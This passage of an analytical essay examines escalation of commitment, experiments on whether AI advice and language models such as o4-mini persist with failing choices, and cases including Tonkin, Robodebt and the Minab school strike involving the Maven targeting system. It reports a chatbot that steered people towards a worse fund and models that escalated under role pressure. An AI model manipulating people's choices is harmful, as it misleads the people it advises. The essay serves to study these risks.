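where V is the value of the finished project, C the remaining cost, S what it could recover by stopping and F the price of getting out. The $60 million appears nowhere in the formula. Obstacles such as contracts, promises and an adversary's troops belong in F, which is why a leader can persist for good reasons with something that should never have started. A project that is 90 per cent complete may also deserve finishing because C is small. People who say "we have come too far to stop" may be making that calculation or committing the sunk-cost error.

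Past spending can still help show how reliable the forecasts are. In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company set out to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. It eventually spent more than $6 billion on a plant that never operated commercially, as *Vicarious Entrapment* recounts. A company can follow the formula at every step and still get this result if it always believes that one more modest sum will finish the job. Earlier overruns are not in themselves a reason to continue or stop, but they are a strong reason to distrust the latest value of C.

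One setback rarely justifies giving up. Suppose a manager thinks a new product has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, and that bad quarters occur 30 per cent of the time for products that will succeed and 60 per cent of the time for products that will fail. If the quarters are independent, each bad one halves the odds of success, which start at four to one. The chance of success therefore falls to 67 per cent after one bad quarter, 50 after two, 33 after three and 20 after four.

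Persisting after the first bad quarter may be sensible, but by the fourth the manager needs another argument for it. Suppose a manager explains away part of each bad result, so that it divides the odds of success by 1.2 instead of by two. After four bad quarters, this manager still believes the product has a 66 per cent chance. The manager took some account of the evidence every quarter, which may be why people find this kind of error difficult to notice in their own reasoning.

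*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) treats abandoning a successful course of action too early as a common and potentially costly error, alongside persisting too long with a failing one. A correction therefore deserves the same scrutiny as the label it replaces. An army that withdrew every time an analyst questioned an image would be easy to manipulate, since an enemy could park a few combine harvesters outside a real depot to cast doubt on it.

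### A test of reversibility

To judge how reversible a decision is, we can ask what undoing it would cost, how long that would take, and who has the power to do it. These questions are more useful than asking only whether reversal is allowed, which is often all people mean when they call a decision reversible. The table answers them for several examples. The answers are judgments about invented cases, except the last, which holds for any model that many people have downloaded.

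| Decision | Cost of undoing it | Time needed | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a shed "depot" in one database | Almost nothing | Minutes | Any analyst who can edit the entry |
| Send a brigade, on the first day | Fuel and some embarrassment | A day or two | The commander |
| Keep the brigade there, on the tenth day | Lost trust, and perhaps greater danger | Weeks of talks | The government, safely only if the neighbour also withdraws |
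| Build half a factory | Cancellation fees and lost investment | Months | The board |
| Close a school and sell the building | The price of another building | Years | The ministry, if it can find a site and teachers |
| Publish a model's weights | No sum would be enough | Never | Nobody |

The loss from reversing a commitment means little unless it is compared with the harm of leaving the error in place. A $3 million cancellation fee is a serious obstacle for a small firm but negligible for a defence ministry. Estimates of the loss should also include things that don't appear in a budget, such as an ally's trust or the skills of analysts who have left.

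Time matters because an error does not announce itself when it happens. Let D be the time it takes to discover the mistake, R the time it takes to reverse the decision and H the time before the commitment hardens, through a public announcement, for instance, or the arrival of foreign troops. A clean reversal is possible only if

D + R < H

Suppose the brigade needs two days to return and the government will announce the deployment on the fourth day. The army then has less than two days to discover that the depot is a grain shed, but the discovery takes ten. Turning the brigade around is easy in itself, but the army learns of its mistake after the announcement, when reversing the deployment is harder. If the announcement were due after three weeks instead, the army would learn of the mistake with more than a week to spare.

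Often, no one person has both the knowledge and the authority to undo a decision. The second analyst knew about the harvesters but had no authority over the brigade, and the commander, who did, had read only the summary. By the tenth day, the commander needed the government's agreement, and the government needed some assurance about the neighbour. Each additional person whose consent is needed can block a reversal, and some of them may benefit from the existing commitment. If nobody can name who could cancel a decision, it is safer to treat it as irreversible.

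Some commitments that fail this test are still worth making because they are hard to reverse. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the small American garrison in West Berlin protected the city mainly because the United States could not have stood aside if Soviet forces had attacked it. A garrison that Washington could have withdrawn overnight would have given little reassurance. The border government might likewise want its brigade to be difficult to remove, if it had good reason to expect an invasion. That difficulty would also give it a strong reason to send someone to look inside the shed before committing the brigade.

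## Does AI advice make people more likely to persist?

Suppose the manufacturer's forecasting software had recommended building the factory, and the board agreed. When orders fall back, the directors must decide whether to finish it. The software's part in the original decision might make them quicker or slower to stop.

### Two predictions

If Staw was right that escalation comes from self-justification, AI advice should weaken it, because someone who only accepted a recommendation has less need to justify the decision. A director can say that the software's market analysis was wrong, stop the work and keep a good reputation. The students in Staw's study gave less money to a declining division when somebody else had chosen it, and AI advice might have part of the same effect on people who make the choice themselves.

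But directors can also use a recommendation to justify their decision. If they finish the factory and it fails, they can point to the analysis that supported it and share the blame with whoever supplied that analysis. That makes persisting safer for them, even if it is worse for the company.

Both predictions could be right, because they mostly concern advice given at different times. Advice before the original decision affects how responsible people feel for it, while advice after the bad news gives them a reason to continue or to stop. If Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues are right that people persist because they still prefer what they chose, feeling less responsible won't make them much less likely to persist. Advice that made the directors more confident in the factory at the start would then make them slower to give it up, even if none of them felt responsible for choosing it.

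Researchers could separate these effects by repeating Staw's exercise with an AI recommending the first investment to some people, a human recommending it to others, and nobody advising the rest. After the division declined, they could vary whether the adviser recommended continuing or stopping. Very little direct evidence of this kind exists. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by von Weinrich, Schmidt and Flatten on how algorithmic advice affects escalation, but most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments designed to answer other questions.

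### The direction of the advice

*The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) examines how advice from human experts affects investment in failing projects. People invested more when the experts recommended continuing and less when they recommended withdrawing. A warning that the advice might be biased reduced its influence, but even people who knew for certain that the experts were trying to manipulate them could not ignore it completely. This matters in practice because field data suggest that real experts often lean towards continuing, partly because they want to influence the decision.

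AI advice can be at least as persuasive as human advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had a significantly smaller effect. The chatbot was no less persuasive when participants were told that it was a bank's product and that the bank had an interest in their choice. Participants had no earlier investment to defend, so the experiment did not test escalation. In a 2021 experiment, Christoph Keding and Philip Meissner had 150 senior executives weigh AI advice on a research and development investment. They warned that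 managers may rely too heavily on such advice, but they did not test whether managers refuse to abandon a failing project either.

What the AI recommends therefore probably matters more than the fact that an AI recommends it. Software that recommends stopping a project might reduce escalation. Software from a contractor whose income ends when the project does might make escalation worse, and disclosing the contractor's interest might not help much.

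AI advice could also prolong a failing project by making people too optimistic. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a Harvard Business Review experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast a share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT made more optimistic and less accurate forecasts than those who talked with their peers. In the factory example, a higher estimate of the finished building's value was enough to change the decision from "stop" to "finish". A board with an inflated forecast could therefore continue a failing project even if its members felt no pride or fear of blame.

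### Taking advice to avoid blame

An experiment with 143 managers in German-speaking countries provides some support for the prediction that advice protects people from blame. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked the managers to plan a year's production of walking frames. Either a human marketing expert or an AI supplied a sales forecast, which the managers could adjust. The researchers deliberately made the forecast bad by using a method that does not suit rising sales.

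Managers earned slightly more for accuracy, and anyone who missed by more than 10 per cent had to write the board a justification. Some managers were exempt from this if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it was. With a human adviser, managers without the exemption changed the forecast by an average of 5.05 per cent, and managers with it by only 2.76 per cent. With an AI adviser, the exemption did not reduce the changes, which averaged 5.18 per cent without it and 5.99 per cent with it. Aschauer and his co-authors suggest that managers expect their superiors to find it more acceptable to blame an expert than a program. However, managers who felt more at ease with the AI changed its forecast less.

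The evidence is thin. Only 23 managers had a human adviser and the excuse, 33 had an AI adviser and the excuse, and the difference between human and AI advisers fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers acknowledge that writing 200 characters is a mild punishment compared with losing a job or a reputation.

However, managers who had the excuse felt less responsible for the final forecast, whether their adviser was a human or an AI. This supports one premise of the prediction that AI advice weakens escalation, namely that AI can reduce felt responsibility. But the reduction came from a rule about who had to explain a failure, not from the advice alone. Executives who have to answer for every decision, whatever their software recommended, might feel just as responsible as they would without it.

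Having followed advice is a useful excuse only if other people accept it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 633 Americans judge people who had divided money between themselves and a climate charity. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points to fine each person. On average, they spent 5.4 points on someone who had acted selfishly without advice, 4.3 on someone who had followed selfish advice, and about 6 on someone who had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference in either case.

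The judges also divided 100 points of responsibility between the person and the adviser. When someone followed selfish advice, they assigned about 38 points to a human adviser and 36 to an AI. The managers who doubted they could blame an AI may therefore have been too pessimistic, although the judges were assessing a moral failing, keeping money from a charity, and a bad sales forecast usually isn't one. A superior with a budget to protect may also be less forgiving than a stranger in an online experiment.

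If people judge failing projects in the same way, a director who finishes the factory on an AI's advice will be blamed less than one who finishes it against that advice. A recorded recommendation to stop would make persisting riskier. It could also help leaders who want to withdraw but fear the loss of trust that Dorison and colleagues found. In the border story, the government would find it easier to announce that the software misread a grain shed than to admit panicking. Nobody seems to have tested whether voters or allies would accept that explanation.

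### Do language models escalate?

People tend to follow advice, so it matters whether AI systems that give it favour continuing. Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials with o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first 2,000, the model did Staw's exercise. The table shows how much of the $20 million it gave, on average, to the division that had received the earlier investment.

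| Who chose the division | It then improved | It then declined |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

Staw's students gave the most money to a failing division that they had chosen themselves, whereas the model gave such a division the least. Barkett and colleagues call this rational divestment. They may be right, but the model may simply have followed recent results, as the participants in the Polish replication did. The prompts also kept Staw's dates and division names, so the model could have recognised a famous experiment. The table does show that having made the original choice hardly affected how the model later allocated money.

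In the next 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed a second. When the vice-president wanted to reinvest in a division that had declined, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. It supported moving money out of a failing division only 12.6 per cent of the time and reinvesting in a successful one only 5.6 per cent of the time, but it supported moving money away from a successful division 85.8 per cent of the time. It is hard to see what reasoning about costs and benefits would produce that pattern. The model's rejection of every plan to reinvest in a declining division is therefore weak evidence of good judgment, since a model that rejects most plans, good or bad, will also reject those that escalate.

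### Pairs of models

Barkett and colleagues then had two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment before the decision. In 249 trials, one copy was a vice-president with the sole power to decide and the other was an assistant who could only advise. These pairs escalated 46.2 per cent of the time. In the other 251 trials, the copies were peers who decided together, and they escalated 99.2 per cent of the time.

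The paper describes the escalation rate with an adviser as moderate, but it is high compared with the rate for the model alone. When the model worked alone and the division it had chosen declined, it never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation means giving the failing division the larger share, the model's rate without an adviser was zero.

This experiment is worth repeating. Every discussion concerned a failing investment, so the results cannot show whether pairs persist with failures in particular or with any earlier choice. The reported averages are also inconsistent. The paper gives the average share for one of the divisions as 46.2 per cent in trials with an adviser, 99.2 per cent in trials between peers and 48.7 per cent overall, but the two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73 per cent. The first two figures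 are identical to the escalation rates, so perhaps somebody copied them into the wrong column. The counts of escalating pairs, however, are consistent with the paper's statistical test.

If the finding holds, adding a second copy of a model as a check could be worse than using one copy alone. Correlated errors would only make the check useless, but here the discussion itself apparently made the decision worse. Barkett and colleagues suspect that the search for consensus reinforces poor decisions. They tested only pairs of the same model, so larger or more varied teams might behave differently.

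### A model under personal pressure

For the last 2,000 trials, the researchers wrote a prompt full of reasons to persist. The model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was now declining while another was gaining ground. The character owned stock options that depended on the declining division, feared losing their job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model had to divide $50 million between the two divisions.

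It gave the failing division an average of 68.95 per cent of the money, or about $34.5 million. In more than 97 per cent of trials, it gave that division at least 60 per cent.

This is weaker evidence of escalation than it appears from the figures. No comparison group received the same problem without the pressures, so the experiment cannot show which pressures mattered or whether the model would have favoured that division anyway. The model also had no earlier investment to justify. And the prompt asked it to play an executive whose stock options depended on the division, so it may have been accurately playing a character with a selfish reason to fund it.

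The result still bears on how organisations set up their systems, because they often give a model a role and a background. A company probably wouldn't tell its planning software about a divorce, but it might well describe it as a long-standing member of the team behind a product. Barkett and colleagues recommend testing for milder forms of attachment like this, because they consider their own prompt extreme.

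### Later tests of newer models

OpenAI's o4-mini is now well behind the best models, and later experiments have had mixed results. Some newer models almost entirely avoid the error when the question describes a sunk cost openly. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B under twelve conditions, with 160 responses in each. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the share of responses that favoured continuing by less than two percentage points in every condition, compared with about 35 points in people. But the scenarios nearly gave the model the answer by stating that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective.

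Past spending can also influence a model that still makes the right decision. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev rejected a bad investment in all 2,000 responses. Yet an earlier investment raised the average probability it assigned to investing from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent in one version of the question, and from zero to about 9 per cent in another. A shift of that size could change the outcome of a close decision.

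Older models seem to have done worse. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in business scenarios and found each bias in at least some of the models. According to *CogBias* (2026), the models recommended continuing with failing projects when the scenario mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value.

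Models can also persist in tests where they carry out a task instead of answering a question about one. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a task in which people keep pursuing a goal long after another has become better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people do, though it may have learned from the original study's published data.

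*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a record of failed searches and measured how often they then changed strategy, compared with agents given a neutral record. After two failed searches, Alibaba's Qwen was much less likely to switch. The other models showed smaller drops or none.

An agent investigating the depot would be in a similar position. It might search for fuel deliveries to the shed, then ammunition deliveries, find neither, and keep looking for military supplies when it should be checking the harvest calendar. A model that answers every textbook question about sunk costs correctly could still do this, because the task contains no mention of money already spent and no question about whether to stop.

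## Has a routine error ever led to a strategic commitment?

The border story is invented, and most of the experiments described so far test one link at a time. Four real cases come close to showing the whole chain, in different ways: a sea battle that never took place, an embassy that American planners mistook for an arms agency, an Australian scheme that billed people for debts they did not owe, and a missile strike on an Iranian school. Nobody used AI in the first two, and the third needed only simple arithmetic. These three are still worth studying because people can pass on, build on and defend an error whatever produced it.

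### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS Maddox, an American destroyer gathering signals intelligence off their coast. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack, and this time Johnson ordered air strikes. On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution by 416 votes to none in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The resolution supported "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. Johnson later relied on it to send hundreds of thousands of troops to Vietnam.

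The second attack never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reconstructed the night in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, an internal study that the agency declassified in 2005. The trouble began when staff at a listening station in South Vietnam intercepted an order for some North Vietnamese boats to make ready, made the routine judgment that an attack was starting, and sent an urgent warning. According to Hanyok, the North Vietnamese navy did nothing that night except salvage boats damaged on 2 August.

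The destroyers' crews were therefore expecting torpedoes. Their radar showed contacts that came and went, and the Maddox's sonar operators reported one torpedo after another. They were probably hearing their own ship as it turned sharply. Within hours Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might account for many of the reports. He suggested a complete evaluation before any further action.

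Herrick's doubts reached Washington, but senior officials set them aside, largely because of another intercept that looked like North Vietnam's own account of the battle. In the NSA's translation, the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two ships", which matched the destroyers' claim to have sunk two boats. Hanyok found that the listening station's earlier version had "two comrades" instead of two ships. The message probably described the earlier fight on 2 August. The NSA's summaries also omitted most of the relevant intercepts from the night of the reported battle, which would have shown that North Vietnam's boats were busy with something else.

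Officials in Washington had three signs of an attack, but the signs were not independent. The warning had influenced how the ships' crews interpreted their instruments, and the crews' reports influenced how analysts read the later intercept. The lorries and the depot in the border story depended on each other in the same way.

Hanyok considered the first misreading an honest mistake, but he concluded that NSA staff then selected and altered evidence to support it. He found no sign that politicians had told them to. If he is right, the later stages involved something worse than overconfidence, and attaching a probability to each report would not have been enough to prevent it.

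It is harder to say how much the error mattered to Johnson's decision, but it seems to have decided the timing of the first air strikes, and perhaps the size of the congressional vote, more than the general direction of policy. Officials had drafted a congressional resolution that spring, and military planners already had a list of targets in North Vietnam. Johnson was also running for election against Barry Goldwater, who accused him of weakness. When Viet Cong fighters attacked an American base at Pleiku in February 1965, Johnson bombed the North again and soon began a sustained campaign. He would probably have found another occasion to bomb the North if no attack had been reported on 4 August. But he had let a real attack pass without retaliation two days earlier, so the false report did change what he did that week.

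The commitment also outlasted the evidence for it. Senators at hearings in 1968 openly questioned whether the second attack had happened, and Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971. President Richard Nixon continued the war anyway, claiming authority as commander-in-chief. By then the United States had many reasons for staying, few of them related to the Maddox.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

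On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. The crew hit their assigned target, but the CIA had meant to select the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. An officer had the arms agency's correct street address but no map that marked the building. The officer estimated its position from addresses on nearby streets, using a method intended for navigation on land, and picked the wrong building. Reviewers at several levels then checked the target against databases of places that pilots must not bomb, but these still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Some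 American officials knew where the embassy had moved, but nobody involved in the review asked them.

More reviews of this kind would have added almost nothing, because all the reviewers relied on the same outdated record. Calling a diplomat who had been to a reception at the embassy would have helped more.

One intelligence officer, who was not responsible for the target, remembered information that put the arms agency a block away and raised doubts with colleagues, but the target stayed on the list. The officer raised them again on the day of the attack, but too late. Even this officer thought only that the bombs might hit the wrong building, and did not know it was an embassy.

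Crowds in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy, and protesters in Chengdu set fire to the American consul's residence. China suspended military contacts and rejected the American explanation. In October 1999 the British *Observer* and the Danish *Politiken* reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, which American and British officials denied. If the newspapers were right, the bombing was not an error and does not belong in this section. The account of a mistake is better documented, although most of the documents come from the American government, which carried out the bombing.

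The crisis passed fairly quickly. American leaders called the bombing a mistake within a day and apologised. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. By November the two governments had signed a trade agreement that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization.

A small error in locating a building had reached presidents, but no strategic commitment depended on it. NATO was already bombing Yugoslavia and would have continued without this target. Neither government had a policy that made sense only if the building was an arms agency, so the United States could admit the error without abandoning a policy. In the border story, by contrast, the neighbour's troops gave the government a reason to keep its brigade in place.

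### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that people had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips or other details, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

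Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system counts that A$1,000 as unreported earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and issues a demand for repayment. Averaging also understates the person's income in the working months, but the person received no benefits then, so that error cannot offset the other.

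The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced how the idea became policy. Staff had previously used averaging in a limited number of cases. In 2014, officials looking for savings proposed using it on a vast scale with much less human checking. That December, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law, and the commission found that the cabinet had been misled. This is a very clear example of Hill's theory of qualification attrition, although some of the people who left out the doubts apparently did so knowingly.

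The government then budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings from the scheme. Abandoning the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere or admitting to a larger deficit. But some of the savings were not real, because the government had no right to keep money it had collected unlawfully.

People who received the letters complained loudly from late 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, but it kept using averaging. The rulings were private, so an appeal would have drawn much more attention to them. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the practice was unlawful, but the department left its advice in draft. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then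 it had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

Some of the persistence looks like escalation of commitment, since ministers and officials kept defending a scheme they had designed or promoted. But the shortfall in savings, the fear of repaying people and the wish to avoid blame would have led newcomers to defend it too. One case is not enough to separate these causes.

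Robodebt shows more of the five links than either military case. It differs from the border story mainly in the order of events. An occasional shortcut moved up the hierarchy and became national policy, and most of the individual errors came afterwards, when the software applied that policy to hundreds of thousands of people. The system contained no machine learning, and a clerk could have made the same mistake by hand, though far less often.

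### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016.

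President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video the next day of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. Later that month, officials told several news organisations that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. A UN fact-finding mission has since concluded that an American strike hit the school with two cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

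The number of dead is still uncertain. The UN mission reported 157, including 123 children. The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation, reported at least 175. Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* mentions a confirmed Iranian count of about 155.

How the school became a target is less certain than who struck it. In April, investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections, and Newsweek reported on 26 November that they were still unpublished. Nearly everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Several news organisations agree on the main points, but they may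 have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the review reportedly found

The most widely reported finding is that the target record was out of date. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg's sources said military records still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

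According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected. The correction in the border story came ten days too late, but the military reportedly had this one almost seven years before it was needed.

In a separate report, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated prompts to recheck outdated targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The prompts were general alerts built into the Pentagon's own target-development platform. The two reports are compatible, because a warning that a record is old does not show that the building has become a school. But they suggest different remedies. Connecting the databases would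 have delivered the analyst's note, but people who were already dismissing alerts might have dismissed the note too.

Staff cuts may have removed another check. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent mistaken attacks on civilians. Bloomberg found that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence to the cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The specialists might not have caught the mistake, but they would have had a reason to look for schools, and the wall had been visible in satellite images for about ten years.

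### How much did AI contribute?

The software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that in the Iran campaign it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to attack a target and suggested how. Bloomberg's sources said that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much.

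Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and suspected ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* bases the conclusion in its title on its own sources. In October David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment and not a finding from the inquiry.

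Maven reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the officials quoted by The New York Times said it helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. No published evidence shows that Claude selected the school.

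Most of these statements can be true together. People apparently failed to update a record, software used the record to recommend a target, and other people approved the recommendation. Automation bias could have contributed even if a human made the final call, because the term describes how humans make such calls. If Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are both right, staff trusted the recommendation but disregarded the alerts about old intelligence. They would then have been more willing to accept output that helped them work quickly than output that slowed them down, which too much trust in computers only partly explains.

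Maven's accuracy at recognising objects, which critics often mention, may not be relevant, because none of the accounts of the inquiry describes software mistaking a picture of a school for a picture of a base. Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published in 2024, now old, put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, falling below 30 per cent in bad conditions, and human analysts' at 84 per cent. Better image recognition could even have helped, if someone had used it to compare the old record with a recent photograph.

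Speed is a more plausible way for AI to have contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work of drawing up lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check one target properly. Checking a thousand would then take 50 analysts a 40-hour week. Analysts had a better chance of keeping up when people drew up the lists more slowly. If software speeds up only the listing, unchecked targets pile up, and a commander about to start a war may decide not to wait for the checks.

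Nobody knows whether planners working without Maven would have spared the school. The outdated record would still have existed, and American forces have made similar mistakes before. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls two strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other, in 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

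Minab is an incomplete example of the five links. The reports support acceptance, and they describe a correction that was not passed on, which is the reverse of a doubt being dropped from a summary. But the school was one entry on a long list, and nobody has suggested that its label influenced the decision to go to war. That decision came first, and the hurry it created may have made the error easier to miss. The strike cannot be undone, but that is different from leaders refusing to abandon a policy. The government's slowness to accept responsibility is also a different kind of persistence. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that the administration had still not directly accepted the blame after more than 120 days.

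### Maven in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines that question by comparing American strikes in Somalia before and after an early version of Maven arrived. The investigation, published in November 2026, was a collaboration between The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties. American forces brought Maven to a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

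The table gives Airwars' figures for the two years on either side of that date, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
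| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. If the later strikes had been as deadly on average as the earlier ones, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians, which is 35 more than the earlier strikes killed. The actual increase was 54. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average toll per strike, which a few especially deadly attacks could have produced. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could be chance, because only about nine of the earlier strikes harmed any.

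Airwars builds its records mainly from local reports and grades how well the evidence supports each one. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over nearly 19 years, counting only incidents that the military had confirmed or that Airwars considered fairly well supported. The military had confirmed five deaths. The new analysis has a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, more than the archived minimum for the whole campaign, so it may include weaker reports, or Airwars may have revised its records since.

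Even perfect counts would not show that Maven caused the increase, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any software. The "before" period also includes nine months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

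Maven could have contributed, because its purposes included finding more targets and attacking them sooner. A better test would compare similar strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which according to the investigation makes AI's role "nigh impossible" to establish across enough cases. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm, and that finding is better supported.

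Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that he and two friends, who both died, had been driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was somebody's assumption about the people inside.

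### The cases compared

The table compares the four main cases across the five links. It leaves out Somalia because the figures there do not trace any individual error.

| Case | Acceptance | Transmission upward | Accumulation | Commitment | Persistence | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin | Yes | Yes, with contrary evidence left out | Yes | Partly: leaders were already preparing to act | Yes, increasingly for other reasons | None |
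| Belgrade embassy | Yes | Yes | Partly: reviewers shared outdated databases | No | No | None |
| Robodebt | Yes, built into the system | Yes, with legal doubts left out | Yes | Yes, before most of the individual errors | Yes, for about four years | Simple automation only |
| Minab | Reported | Reported: a correction did not arrive | Not shown | No: the war had already been decided on | Not shown | Yes, but its contribution is disputed |

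Tonkin is the closest match to the border story. A low-level misreading passed through every link and contributed to a war, although it was probably not the only cause. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons is similar in both respects. Both errors influenced decisions partly because they supported something that powerful people were already considering, which suggests that an army should check a welcome report at least as carefully as an unwelcome one.

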